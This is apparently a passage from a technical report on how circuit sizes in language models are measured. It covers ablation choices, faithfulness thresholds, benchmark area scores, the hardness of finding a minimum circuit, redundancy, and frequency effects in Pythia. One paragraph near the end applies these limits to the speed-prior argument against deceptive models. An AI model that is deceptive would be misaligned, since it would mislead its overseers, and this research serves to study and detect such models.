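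Miller and colleagues mainly studied the hand-found circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The researchers who found the circuit reported that it recovered 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. In their test, they ablated whole nodes by replacing their activations with averages over prompts with three unrelated names, and they counted each node as part of the circuit only at particular token positions. Miller and colleagues kept the same circuit but varied how they tested it.

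| Change to the test | Effect on measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of averages | Lower (statistically significant only for node ablation) |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more prompts when computing the replacement | Higher, rising steadily with the number of prompts |
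| Use prompts that name the recipient second instead of first | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt instead of dividing the averages | Substantially higher |

Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score, even though it also cuts the omitted connections between the circuit's own nodes, which node ablation leaves intact. This suggests that some of the omitted connections were reducing the logit difference. With edge ablation at the circuit's own token positions, the median score was well above 100 percent. Miller and colleagues think this test best matches what the original researchers claimed.

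The last row of the table is only about arithmetic. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the full model's gives 2.25 / 2.5, or 90 percent. Dividing separately for each prompt gives 75 and 150 percent, which average 112.5 percent. The circuit would therefore meet a threshold of 100 percent only under the second calculation.

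Averages also hide large differences between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average by overshooting on some prompts and failing on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

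They found the same sensitivity in two other hand-found circuits. In the four-layer model that completes Python documentation, edge ablation gave much better scores with average activations than with activations from another prompt. The other circuit, in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Ablating that whole model with averages reduced its accuracy to about 33 percent, the level of guessing. Ablating it with activations from a prompt about another athlete reduced its accuracy to 0 percent, because that athlete always played a different sport, so the inserted activations pointed to the wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0 percent in that test. Its discoverers were looking for where the model recalls the fact and hadn't claimed that the circuit was complete, so the score doesn't refute them.

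These experiments scored fixed circuits and didn't search for a new one under each ablation. The direct evidence that circuit size changes comes from a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head in the second layer, carries only information about token positions. Positions are the same on every prompt, so replacing that edge's activation with one from another prompt changes nothing, and the circuit can omit the edge. Replacing the activation with zeros destroys the position information, so the smallest correct circuit needs this one extra edge under zero ablation.

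Conmy and colleagues had treated the larger circuit as the correct answer when they tested search algorithms on this model, although the algorithms ablated with activations from other prompts or estimated the effect of doing so. Miller and colleagues ran three algorithms, all scoring edges, and treated the smaller circuit as the correct answer. All three recovered it perfectly.

The same thing should happen on a larger scale in a language model. To complete a sentence about Anna and Paul, GPT-2 small must predict that a name comes next and which name it is. Replacing activations with their averages over similar prompts preserves the information that a name is due, so a circuit found this way only has to determine which name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit has to do both. Both circuit sizes are valid, but they are for different behaviors.

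Where the curve is nearly flat, a small change in faithfulness can mean a large change in circuit size. Suppose a different ablation lowers every score in the invented table by 0.02, except the whole network's. At a threshold of 0.95, behavior A then needs 5,000 edges instead of 2,000, and behavior B needs 1,000 instead of 500. Miller and colleagues often measured changes much larger than 0.02. A circuit size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which ablation was used, and comparing sizes from studies that used different ablations is likely to mislead.

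### Averaging over every size

The MIB benchmark avoids choosing a threshold by scoring the whole curve. Its authors wanted to compare search methods, and they noticed that researchers used faithfulness for two purposes. Some wanted the parts that help performance, while others wanted every part with a strong effect, including parts that hurt. Mueller and colleagues therefore defined the two scores that the BlackboxNLP competition later used. With k now standing for the share of edges kept, they are

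CPR = ∫₀¹ F(k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − F(k)| dk

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line F = 1. The benchmark estimates both areas by measuring faithfulness at ten sizes, the same percentages as in the invented table, and joining the points with straight lines.

Mueller and colleagues also selected different circuits for the two scores. For CPR, they kept the edges with the highest attribution scores, so edges that lower performance came last. For CMD, they kept the edges with the largest absolute scores. On indirect object identification in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG with blended inputs had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. The circuits selected for CPR had an average faithfulness about three times the full model's, while those selected for CMD stayed very close to the model.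 Circuit size at the 0.85 threshold should be smaller with the CPR selection, because it leaves out the edges that lower the score.

The benchmark also shows how the ablation used in the search affects the result. It always uses activations from counterfactual prompts for ablation when it evaluates circuits. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the circuits EAP found had a CMD of 0.03 when the search used the same ablation and 0.29 when it used average activations. On the harder set of science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, the corresponding CMDs were 0.18 and 0.20, so a mismatch between the search and the evaluation doesn't always matter this much.

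Using an area lets people rank search methods without choosing a threshold, but it discards the information needed to measure size. For the invented table, the benchmark's calculation gives behavior A a CPR of 0.97 and a CMD of 0.027, and behavior B a CPR of 0.98 and a CMD of 0.017. These scores are nearly equal and slightly favor B, but they don't show that A needs half as many edges as B at a threshold of 0.80 and four times as many at 0.95.

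Large circuits also dominate the area, because the range from 50 to 100 percent of the edges covers half of the horizontal axis, while the range from 0.1 to 1 percent covers less than a hundredth. Hanna and colleagues' circuits for Greater-Than and for naming a capital's country all reached 0.85 with at most 1 percent of the edges. Even circuits made of random edges have a CPR of 0.25 on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The straight-line rule gives the same value to a circuit that scores 0 at every size up to half the network and 1 for the whole network.

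Mueller and colleagues say their measure of circuit size is useful mainly for relative comparisons. For questions about size, the curve is more informative than either area, and the benchmark already measures ten points on it.

### Converting nodes and neurons into edges

Some methods return edges, and others return nodes or parts of nodes. To place them on the same axis, Mueller and colleagues convert everything into edges. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges, and including a fraction of the node counts as the same fraction of those edges. The weighted edge count is

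|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|, summed over the edges (u, v) in the circuit

where N_u is the set of neurons in node u and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. "Neuron" here means one number in the node's output vector. An edge counts as 1 if the circuit contains the whole of the node it leaves, and as ¼ if it contains a quarter of that node. Dividing the total by the number of edges in the network gives a percentage.

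Under this conversion, the first MLP in GPT-2 small is 408 times as large as the last, although each is one node. In the graph with 32,491 edges, the first MLP sends its output to three inputs on each of the 132 later heads, to 11 later MLPs and to the final output, which makes 408 edges. The last MLP has one outgoing edge. The first MLP alone takes up 1.3 percent of the network's edges, which is more than the benchmark's four smallest circuit sizes, the largest of which is 1 percent. With whole nodes, the circuits at several sizes would therefore have been empty, so Mueller and colleagues ran their node-scoring methods on single output numbers instead.

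Even so, node scoring did badly on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.38 compared with 0.03 for EAP. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to each node counting as many edges. Part of the gap therefore comes from how nodes are converted to edges, and a rule that counted fewer edges per node would narrow it.

The benchmark's neurons are also not the ones that researchers count when they ask which neurons fire. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has an output vector of 768 numbers, but it computes that vector from 3,072 neurons inside the block. The weighted edge count sets a price for the 768 and none for the 3,072. Suppose a behavior uses the first MLP, but only 30 of the neurons inside it matter. The same finding then produces three quite different shares:

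| Unit | Count | Total available | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP nodes | 1 | 12 | 8.3% |
| Edges | up to 408 | 32,491 | up to 1.3% |
| MLP neurons | 30 | 36,864 | 0.08% |

An MLP counts as one node whether it contributes through 30 neurons or all 3,072, about a hundred times as many. Two behaviors can therefore have the same node count but use very different numbers of neurons.

The edge count can vary even when researchers know the right circuit. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers, each built with a known circuit for one task. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* describes how to convert these circuits from nodes to edges. For task 113, the listed connections give a circuit of 30 edges. Keeping only those edges can lose part of the computation, because the original test keeps a node's output everywhere the node sends it. Keeping all the outgoing connections gives 587 edges, nearly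 twenty times as many, and reproduces the original outputs almost exactly.

Including all outgoing connections, rather than only the listed edges, can also change which circuit is larger. Task 97 has more listed edges than task 2 (20 versus 14), but fewer edges when all outgoing connections are included (127 versus 177). The two tasks belong to different networks, so this doesn't compare two behaviors in one model.

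### Fixed and adaptive sizes in Qwen3-8B

Many studies set the number of edges in advance instead of using a threshold. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) compared the two approaches in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, which examined whether language models use separate circuits for language and arithmetic, as the human brain appears to do. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for ten tasks in five models, with 500 pairs of original and counterfactual prompts for each task. The tasks included three-term sums, the same sums in words, converting an expression into words, choosing "is" or "are", and choosing "he" or "she".

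For each pair of tasks, they measured how many edges the circuits shared and how well one task's circuit performed the other task. They used three definitions of a circuit: the top 2.5 percent of edges, the top 5 percent, and an "adaptive" circuit, the smallest whose faithfulness on its own task exceeded 0.85. They compared these definitions on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters.

The 2.5 percent circuits were far from equally complete. The table gives their faithfulness on their own tasks.

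| Task | Faithfulness with 2.5% of edges |
|---|---|
| Sums in words | 0.57 |
| Finding the first operation in an expression | 0.57 |
| Sums in digits | 0.60 |
| Finding the head word of a phrase | 0.69 |
| Naming a category (roses → flower) | 0.94 |
| Expression into words | 0.98 |
| Word problems | 0.99 |
| Words into an expression | 0.99 |
| "He" or "she" | 1.01 |
| "Is" or "are" | 1.13 |

Six tasks exceeded 0.85, so their adaptive circuits contain at most 2.5 percent of the edges. The circuits for the other four tasks presumably contain more. This split depends on the threshold, since all ten tasks pass at 0.55 and only five pass at 0.95.

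Kisako and colleagues' main finding was that arithmetic and linguistic circuits shared few edges and that neither kind performed the other's tasks well. This held for all three definitions. They found that the broad pattern at 5 percent resembled the one at 2.5 percent, and that the separation was at least as clear with adaptive circuits.

The results for tasks in between did change. With 2.5 percent of the edges, the circuit for turning an expression into words had a faithfulness of 0.48 on sums in digits, not far below the 0.60 of the sums' own circuit. With adaptive circuits, the two conversion circuits became much less useful for other tasks. Kisako and colleagues argue that 2.5 percent was more than the conversion tasks needed, so their circuits had included edges used for something else. The grouping of tasks also changed, and converting an expression into words now appeared close to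 solving word problems.

Part of the apparent overlap at the fixed size also came from how Kisako and colleagues scaled the results. Their main comparison divides a circuit's score on another task by the score of that task's own circuit. The circuit for naming categories scored 0.29 on sums in digits, and dividing by 0.60, the score of the circuit for those sums, raises this to 0.48. Kisako and colleagues warn that low denominators can exaggerate how well a circuit transfers.

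Kisako and colleagues scored only the first token of each answer, which limits how well the table can compare how much of the network different skills require. Sums and conversions begin with the same expressions, and the sums seem to need more edges. But the first token of a sum depends on the result of the calculation, while the first token of "2 \* 1 + 3" in words is "two", which the model can produce from the first number alone. The small conversion circuit is enough to start the answer, but its size doesn't show how many edges the model needs to write out the whole expression. The conversion results were broadly similar when the researchers scored whole answers with the same circuits, but they didn't search for new circuits using whole answers, so the edge counts still apply only to the first token.

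A fixed size works reasonably well for testing whether two circuits differ, provided the answer stays the same at other sizes, as it did here. It can't show which behavior needs more of the network, because the researcher has given every behavior the same number of edges. An adaptive size allows that comparison, but the result then depends on the threshold and the ablation.

### When the more faithful circuit does worse

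Counting edges at a faithfulness threshold assumes that faithfulness separates good circuits from bad ones. This requires that, of two circuits with the same number of edges, the more faithful one also better reproduces the model's behavior. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found that it sometimes doesn't, and measured how often this happens on ten InterpBench tasks, whose known circuits have between 72 and 587 edges when all outgoing connections are included.

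In the main experiment, the researchers edited known circuits instead of using a search algorithm. They replaced some of each circuit's edges with the same number from outside it, keeping its size fixed. The edits ranged from one edge to 75 percent of the circuit, with 30 random versions for each edit size. The researchers scored every circuit for faithfulness on 100 prompts, using the KL divergence between its output and the intact model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score matched the intact model's answers less often on the second set of prompts.

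| Replacement used to score faithfulness | Misranked pairs of edited circuits (range over ten tasks) | Median loss in matching answers | Misrankings that lose 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 0.7–16.3% | 0.5 points | 24% |
| Average activations | 1.1–21.6% | 1.5 points | 36% |
| Zeros | 8.4–70.2% | 13.7 points | 70% |

Even the known circuit could get a worse faithfulness score than an edited one. With zero ablation, the worse circuit got the better score in 72 percent of the comparisons between the known circuit and an edited one on task 93. On average, the circuit with the better score matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the other circuit.

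The proposed cause is that ablation changes the inputs to the parts that remain. A head inside the circuit still takes input through connections outside it, and ablation replaces that input with values the intact model would not have produced on that prompt. Those values may disrupt one circuit less than another for reasons unrelated to how well each reproduces the model.

To test this, the researchers selected 100 misranked pairs, half from InterpBench and half from ordinary pretrained models, and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 pairs, including 47 of the 50 from InterpBench, and all 96 reversals held on new prompts. This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to misranking. Restoring the signals doesn't provide a better score, however, because they may carry information that the circuit could not have computed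 itself.

Matching answers also has limits as a standard of comparison. The researchers measured it while ablating with activations from other prompts, so that replacement's advantage in the table probably comes partly from being used on both sides of the comparison. A match also doesn't prove that a circuit uses the model's mechanism. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since a tiny change in probabilities can switch the top answer while a larger change elsewhere leaves it unchanged.

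Among circuits from search algorithms, misranking was more common in pretrained models than in the networks with known circuits. When the ablation used activations from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 8.7 percent of the pairs from InterpBench and 18.0 percent of those from four tasks in pretrained models. When it used zeros, the rates were 28.9 and 41.2 percent. Of the four search methods, EAP-IG had the lowest rate on InterpBench, 2.5 percent, and the highest on the pretrained models, 24.4 percent. A method's record on networks with known circuits may therefore be a poor guide to how far to trust the gate on a real model. Using the logit difference instead of KL divergence doesn't help. Over all fourteen tasks, with activations from other prompts, the logit difference misranked 6.1 percent of the edited pairs and KL divergence misranked 3.7 percent.

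A faithfulness threshold can make the reported edge count too high or too low. Suppose two circuits each have 200 edges, with faithfulness scores of 0.84 and 0.86, and the threshold is 0.85. If the circuit at 0.84 reproduces more of the model's answers, the better circuit fails the threshold and the worse one passes. A search that found only the better circuit would continue to a larger size and report too many edges, while a search that found only the worse one would stop at 200 and report too few.

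When the ablation uses activations from other prompts, most of these errors on InterpBench reduce the share of matching answers by less than a percentage point, so they shouldn't overturn a large difference in circuit size between two behaviors. They could easily overturn a difference like 200 versus 300 edges for the two Greater-Than variants. When the ablation uses zeros, the errors are too frequent and too large for the gate to be reliable. A simple precaution is to check how often the circuit gives the intact model's answer on new prompts before reporting its size.

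## Whether a behavior has one smallest circuit

Circuits of different sizes can pass the same test even when the threshold, the ablation and the unit are fixed. Suppose a network has four parts, A, B1, B2 and B3. It gives the right answer whenever A is intact, and also whenever B1, B2 and B3 are all intact. Both {A} and {B1, B2, B3} are then complete circuits for the behavior, and the second is three times the size of the first.

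A greedy search such as ACDC never restores a part it has removed. If it tests A first, the three Bs still give the right answer, so it removes A. Removing any of the Bs would now break the behavior, so the search ends with three parts. If it tests one of the Bs first, it removes that B, and then only A can give the right answer. The search removes the other two Bs and ends with one part. Six of the 24 orders begin with A, so a search in random order would return three parts a quarter of the time.

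The three-part circuit is minimal, because removing any part breaks the behavior, but it isn't the minimum circuit, since a smaller one exists. How much of a network a behavior needs depends on the minimum circuit, and greedy deletion can at best show that a circuit is minimal.

### How hard it is to find the minimum

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem for MLPs, with single neurons as the parts. In the basic version, the task is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one given input. This is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is thought to be harder still.

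Finding the smallest circuit remains hard even if the network's depth or the circuit's size is limited. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even an approximation within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or within whatever percentage of it the user chooses.

The problem is even harder in networks with loops, as Sharma and Srivastava (2020) showed for models of biological neurons in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*. In such a network, even working out whether the output neuron will ever fire is very hard. A dense transformer has no loops within a forward pass, so their result doesn't apply to it directly.

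These are all worst-case results. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. They also identified a weaker goal that an efficient algorithm can reach, which is to find a quasi-minimal circuit. Such a circuit reproduces the behavior and contains at least one known part whose removal would break it, but the other parts may be unnecessary. In the four-part network, {A, B1} is quasi-minimal because it needs A, even though B1 does nothing. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems, but Adolfi and colleagues argue that it is well equipped to find quasi-minimal circuits.

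### What a search can prove

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes four grades of minimality and the algorithms that reach them. The paper uses "subset-minimal" for what this report calls minimal, and "cardinally minimal" for the minimum.

| Grade | Guarantee | Tests of faithfulness for n parts |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing one known part breaks the circuit | About log n |
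| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Up to about n² |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | About n, if adding parts never breaks a faithful circuit |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller faithful circuit exists | Can grow exponentially |

Binary search finds a circuit of the first grade of minimality by putting the parts in a fixed order and looking for the point at which removing one more breaks the behavior. A single greedy pass tests each part once. An exhaustive version repeats the pass until it can't remove anything else, which guarantees a locally minimal circuit. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, binary search would need roughly 15 tests, the single pass 32,491, and the exhaustive version up to a billion.

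A locally minimal circuit can still contain unnecessary parts. Suppose one part writes the correct answer, a second adds 5 to it and a third subtracts 5. Removing only the second or only the third makes the answer wrong, but removing both leaves it correct, so a search that removes one part at a time would keep both.

A greedy pass avoids the problem if adding parts to a faithful circuit can never make it unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't have this property, since they can fall as edges are added. Hadad and colleagues therefore use a stricter test based on a neural network verifier, a program that proves limits on a network's output over a continuous range of inputs. The circuit's output must stay within a set tolerance of the model's for every input in the range, and for every combination of values that the parts outside the circuit could take over a range of inputs at least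 as wide. A larger circuit leaves fewer parts free to vary, so under certain conditions adding parts can't make it fail the test, and one greedy pass produces a minimal circuit.

The method can also produce a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of parts whose removal breaks every circuit. In the four-part network, the smallest blocking sets are {A, B1}, {A, B2} and {A, B3}. Any faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each, and the smallest selection that does so is {A}, which is the minimum circuit. In a larger network, the algorithm lists only blocking sets up to a certain size. The smallest selection with a part from each listed set may then not produce the behavior, but no faithful circuit can be smaller than that selection.

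A lower bound on circuit size can show that one behavior needs more of the network than another, which the upper bounds from ordinary searches can't show on their own. For example, if behavior X has a known circuit of 20 parts and behavior Y has a lower bound of 25, then Y needs more parts than X.

So far the method works only on small networks. Hadad and colleagues tested it on classifiers for handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and images from a taxiing aircraft, of the kind used in an annual verification competition. They counted neurons in the digit classifier and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) in the others. The certified circuits averaged between about 5 and 66 parts. In some runs, the greedy circuit was as small as the lower bound, which proves it was a minimum.

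The stricter test made some circuits larger. For handwritten digits, greedy search with sampled inputs found circuits averaging 12.6 neurons in 0.3 seconds. Requiring a proof over a range of inputs raised the average to 15.8 neurons and the time to about ten minutes. Only 19 percent of the circuits from the faster search were faithful over the whole range. For traffic signs, the two methods gave almost the same average size, 28.9 and 29.6 filters. Verifiers are still too limited for state-of-the-art models, so these guarantees aren't available for the language-model circuits discussed here.

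### Rare and common tokens in Pythia

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a difference between two circuits means that the network computes something different. They used five models from Pythia, a family of language models with public training data, so they could measure how often each token occurs in that data. The task was always to copy a token. The model reads five tokens, then a target token, then ten distractors, then the first five tokens again, and has to produce the target.

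The researchers varied only token frequency. They made four bands, from rare to very common, each with 703 lowercase words matched for length. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three independently drawn sets of prompts for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours. They chose each model's cutoff τ using the control condition and applied it to every band.

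In the table, overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Model | Edges in the network | Average share kept | Approximate edges kept | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
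| 1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In the four larger models, circuits for rare tokens were consistently bigger. The 410M model's circuits had about 3,950 edges for the rarest band and 3,300 for the most common, and the 1.4B model's had about 2,580 and 2,010. The 70M model showed the opposite pattern, but it copied the token correctly only 30 to 67 percent of the time. The larger models were right at least 92.9 percent of the time in every band, so failures on rare tokens don't explain the difference in size.

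The lists of edges varied even when token frequency stayed the same, so differences between them don't establish that copying a rare token takes more computation. In the 1.4B model, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges appeared in all three circuits for the same frequency band. These circuits were still interchangeable. Across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on another draw's prompts was 99 to 102 percent of its accuracy on its own draw's prompts.

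The circuits for different bands were also largely interchangeable. ACDC selected different edges from one condition to another, but most of the conditions shared enough edges to do the task. The edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70M, although the edges that appeared in all five recovered only 14 percent in the 1.4B model.

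Edges found in only one condition weren't specialized for it either. In the 1.4B model, adding them to the edges common to all conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by one point. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization". They attribute it to networks often having several routes to the same result, with small differences between prompts determining which route ACDC keeps.

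The looser test described earlier, which keeps every outgoing edge of the selected nodes, would have hidden much of this. In the 1.4B model, it raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions from about 12 to about 97 percent.

### What a larger circuit says about computation

The extra edges for rare tokens are weak evidence of extra computation. The rare-token circuits were about 20 to 30 percent larger in the 410M and 1.4B models, but moving τ to the next value the researchers tried changed circuit size by a factor of two or three. They also matched the circuits on τ rather than on faithfulness. If removing an edge changes the predictions slightly more for rare tokens, ACDC will keep more edges for them at the same τ.

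The search method matters even more. On the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits the same size as ACDC's recovered at most 15 percent of the model's accuracy, and EAP-IG needed two to five times as many edges to recover at least half. A researcher who used ACDC for common tokens and EAP-IG for rare ones would find a large difference in circuit size, mostly because of the search method.

The pattern also did not appear in a second task, choosing "is" or "are" after a subject and a distracting noun of the opposite number. In the 160M model, the average circuit grew from 92 edges for rare subjects to 109 for more common ones. But edges shared by at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. These shared sets had between 28 and 367 edges, depending on the model, and the individual circuits averaged between 30 and 386. ACDC's choice of edges therefore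 varies somewhat more than the number it selects.

Some of the extra edges for rare tokens do seem to be useful. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92 percent accurate on the two more common bands, while the smaller circuits from the common bands were only 72 percent accurate on the rarer ones because they left out edges that help with rare tokens.

A different measurement gives better evidence of extra work. Bayat Makou and colleagues read out a prediction after each layer to see when it settled on the final answer. It settled 61 to 72 percent of the way through the network for common tokens and 78 to 90 percent of the way through for rare ones. An edge count doesn't record this delay. The delay may mean that rare tokens need more steps in sequence, but its cause is unclear.

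The researchers also checked that their tests could detect a real difference in computation. They trained small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules, where a cue at the start of the prompt indicated which rule to apply. Under the first rule, the model had to copy a token from the prompt. Under the second, it had to look up the query token in a table memorized during training and ignore the rest of the prompt. In six models, ablating attention heads damaged copying while ablating MLPs damaged the lookup, so the two rules used different parts of the network. This time, the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

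The copying circuits had 73 to 91 edges and the lookup circuits had 29 to 47, but copying doesn't necessarily use about twice as much of the network. The lookup depends on MLPs, and a large lookup table could occupy many of their neurons while adding very few edges.

### Redundancy and self-repair

In the four-part network, three reasonable measures of how much of the network the behavior uses have different values. The minimum circuit has one part. An experimenter has to ablate at least two parts, A and one of the Bs, to break the behavior. All four parts belong to some minimal circuit. Without redundancy, the first and last numbers would be the same.

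Real networks have a more awkward form of redundancy, known as self-repair or the Hydra effect. When an experimenter ablates an important attention head, backup heads contribute more and partly compensate for it. Bayat Makou and colleagues review earlier studies that found backup heads in transformers, including in the circuit for indirect object identification.

For example, suppose a main head adds 3 to the logit difference and a backup head adds 0.5, for a total of 3.5. The backup head reads the main head's output and contributes little while the main head is active. If an experimenter ablates the main head, the backup's contribution rises to 2.5. The logit difference then falls by only 1, although the main head contributed 3.

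A search that removes any head whose ablation lowers the score by less than 1.2 would remove the main head if it tested that head first. Removing the backup would then lower the score by 2.5, so the search would keep it. The resulting circuit would contain only the backup, with a faithfulness of 2.5 / 3.5 = 0.71 if the fully ablated model scores zero. If the search tested the backup first, it would return only the main head, with a faithfulness of 0.86. Both circuits have one head, but the backup contributed little in the intact model.

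Ablating edges can avoid some self-repair, at least where the backup responds to the main head through a separate edge. If the experimenter cuts only the edge from the main head to the output, the backup still receives the main head's signal and stays inactive, so the score falls by 3.

Self-repair can make a count underestimate how much of the network supports a behavior, because the search discards any part that the remaining parts can replace. It can also make the count overestimate the size of the smallest circuit. If the main route has one head and the backup route has three, a search that removes the main head will return a circuit of three heads.

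The *kill* measure described earlier can reveal such backups. Adolfi and colleagues describe a more thorough test, which checks whether the output stays the same no matter which group of up to k parts is removed from a chosen set. This is hard in general but feasible if the set is small. In the four-part network, the behavior survives the removal of any one part but not of certain pairs.

For a speed prior, redundancy makes a small minimum circuit weaker evidence that a behavior uses little computation. A network with three complete copies of a mechanism uses about three times as much capacity for it as a network with one copy, but both have the same minimum circuit size.

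### How much a circuit belongs to its task

Reporting one circuit for a behavior assumes that the network uses much the same parts on every prompt. It also helps if those parts are specific to the behavior. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether both hold, using five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice question about colors, and the easy and hard sets of a science exam.

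They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task by taking the 10 percent of nodes with the highest attribution scores. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the nodes and once with single MLP neurons. They ran both versions with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP replaces the gradient with a different signal passed back from the output.

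| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent from one prompt to the next, but those found with EAP-IG were barely specific to their task. For example, ablating the addition circuit harmed the other tasks about as much as ablating those tasks' own circuits did. Circuits of neurons were much more specific, but very few neurons recurred across prompts. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they ablated with averages instead of zeros. In a preliminary test on one model, circuits of SAE features behaved much like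 circuits of neurons.

There were exceptions. Ablating the neuron circuit for indirect object identification didn't affect that task at all. For addition, the heads and MLP blocks that weren't in another task's circuit were fairly specific. Ablating them removed 95 percent of accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks.

The low consistency of neurons makes it hard to say how many a task uses. The model with the fewest neurons has 229,376, so a circuit for one prompt contains about 22,900. With a reuse of 3.9 percent, about 900 of those also belong to the task's circuit. Each neuron in the task's circuit appears in at least half of the prompts' circuits, so the task's circuit has between about 900 and 1,800 neurons. Raising that threshold to 85 percent would leave almost none. The task's circuit is therefore at least twelve times smaller than the circuit for one prompt, and its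 size depends heavily on the threshold.

The circuits also depended more on the scoring method than on the task. Among circuits of heads and MLP blocks, those EAP-IG found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while those EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23.

### Why circuit sizes don't add up

Some of the overlap between tasks comes from parts that nearly every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 nodes belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the start of the text, and the other two attended to whatever was relevant in each task. Such parts count toward the size of every circuit that includes them, although the network has only one copy of each.

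Suppose two circuits of 100 nodes each have an overlap of 0.56, the average in that study. They share about 72 nodes and together contain about 128 distinct nodes. Adding their sizes gives 200, which overstates the total by more than half. In the 70M Pythia model, copying a token uses 31 percent of the edges. Four behaviors of that size would add up to 124 percent of the network's edges.

Counting shared nodes only once gives the correct total for two particular circuits, but that total may not be the minimum for the two behaviors together. Suppose the smallest circuit for behavior X is {A1, A2}, the smallest for behavior Y is {B1, B2}, and a third circuit, {S1, S2, S3}, can perform both. The two smallest circuits have four nodes between them, but the network could perform both behaviors with just the three S nodes.

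This affects the argument that a speed prior would count against deceptive models. That argument depends on how much more of the network a model needs to do both the task and the deceptive reasoning than to do the task alone. Measuring a circuit for the deceptive reasoning separately and adding its size to that of the task's circuit could greatly exaggerate this difference. In the example, a network that already uses the S parts for X needs no more parts for Y, even though the smallest circuit for Y has two.

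## Counting the neurons that fire and the neurons that matter

An experimenter can count active neurons without a search, by running the model once and tallying the MLP neurons whose activation isn't zero. This is easiest in networks that use ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into exactly zero. A neuron whose weighted sum is −3 outputs 0 and adds nothing to the residual stream on that token.

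*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) counted active neurons in T5, which fills in missing stretches of text, and ViT, which classifies images. On average, 3.0 percent of activations were nonzero in T5-Base and 6.3 percent in ViT-B16. Each MLP in these models has 3,072 neurons, so about 92 neurons per layer fire on a token in T5-Base and about 194 on an image patch in ViT-B16. Before training, about half of the neurons fire, because random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often.

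The active neurons vary from token to token. In the first layer of a trained T5-Base, every neuron fired at least once across about 410,000 tokens, but about 93.5 percent of them fired on fewer than 10 percent of the tokens.

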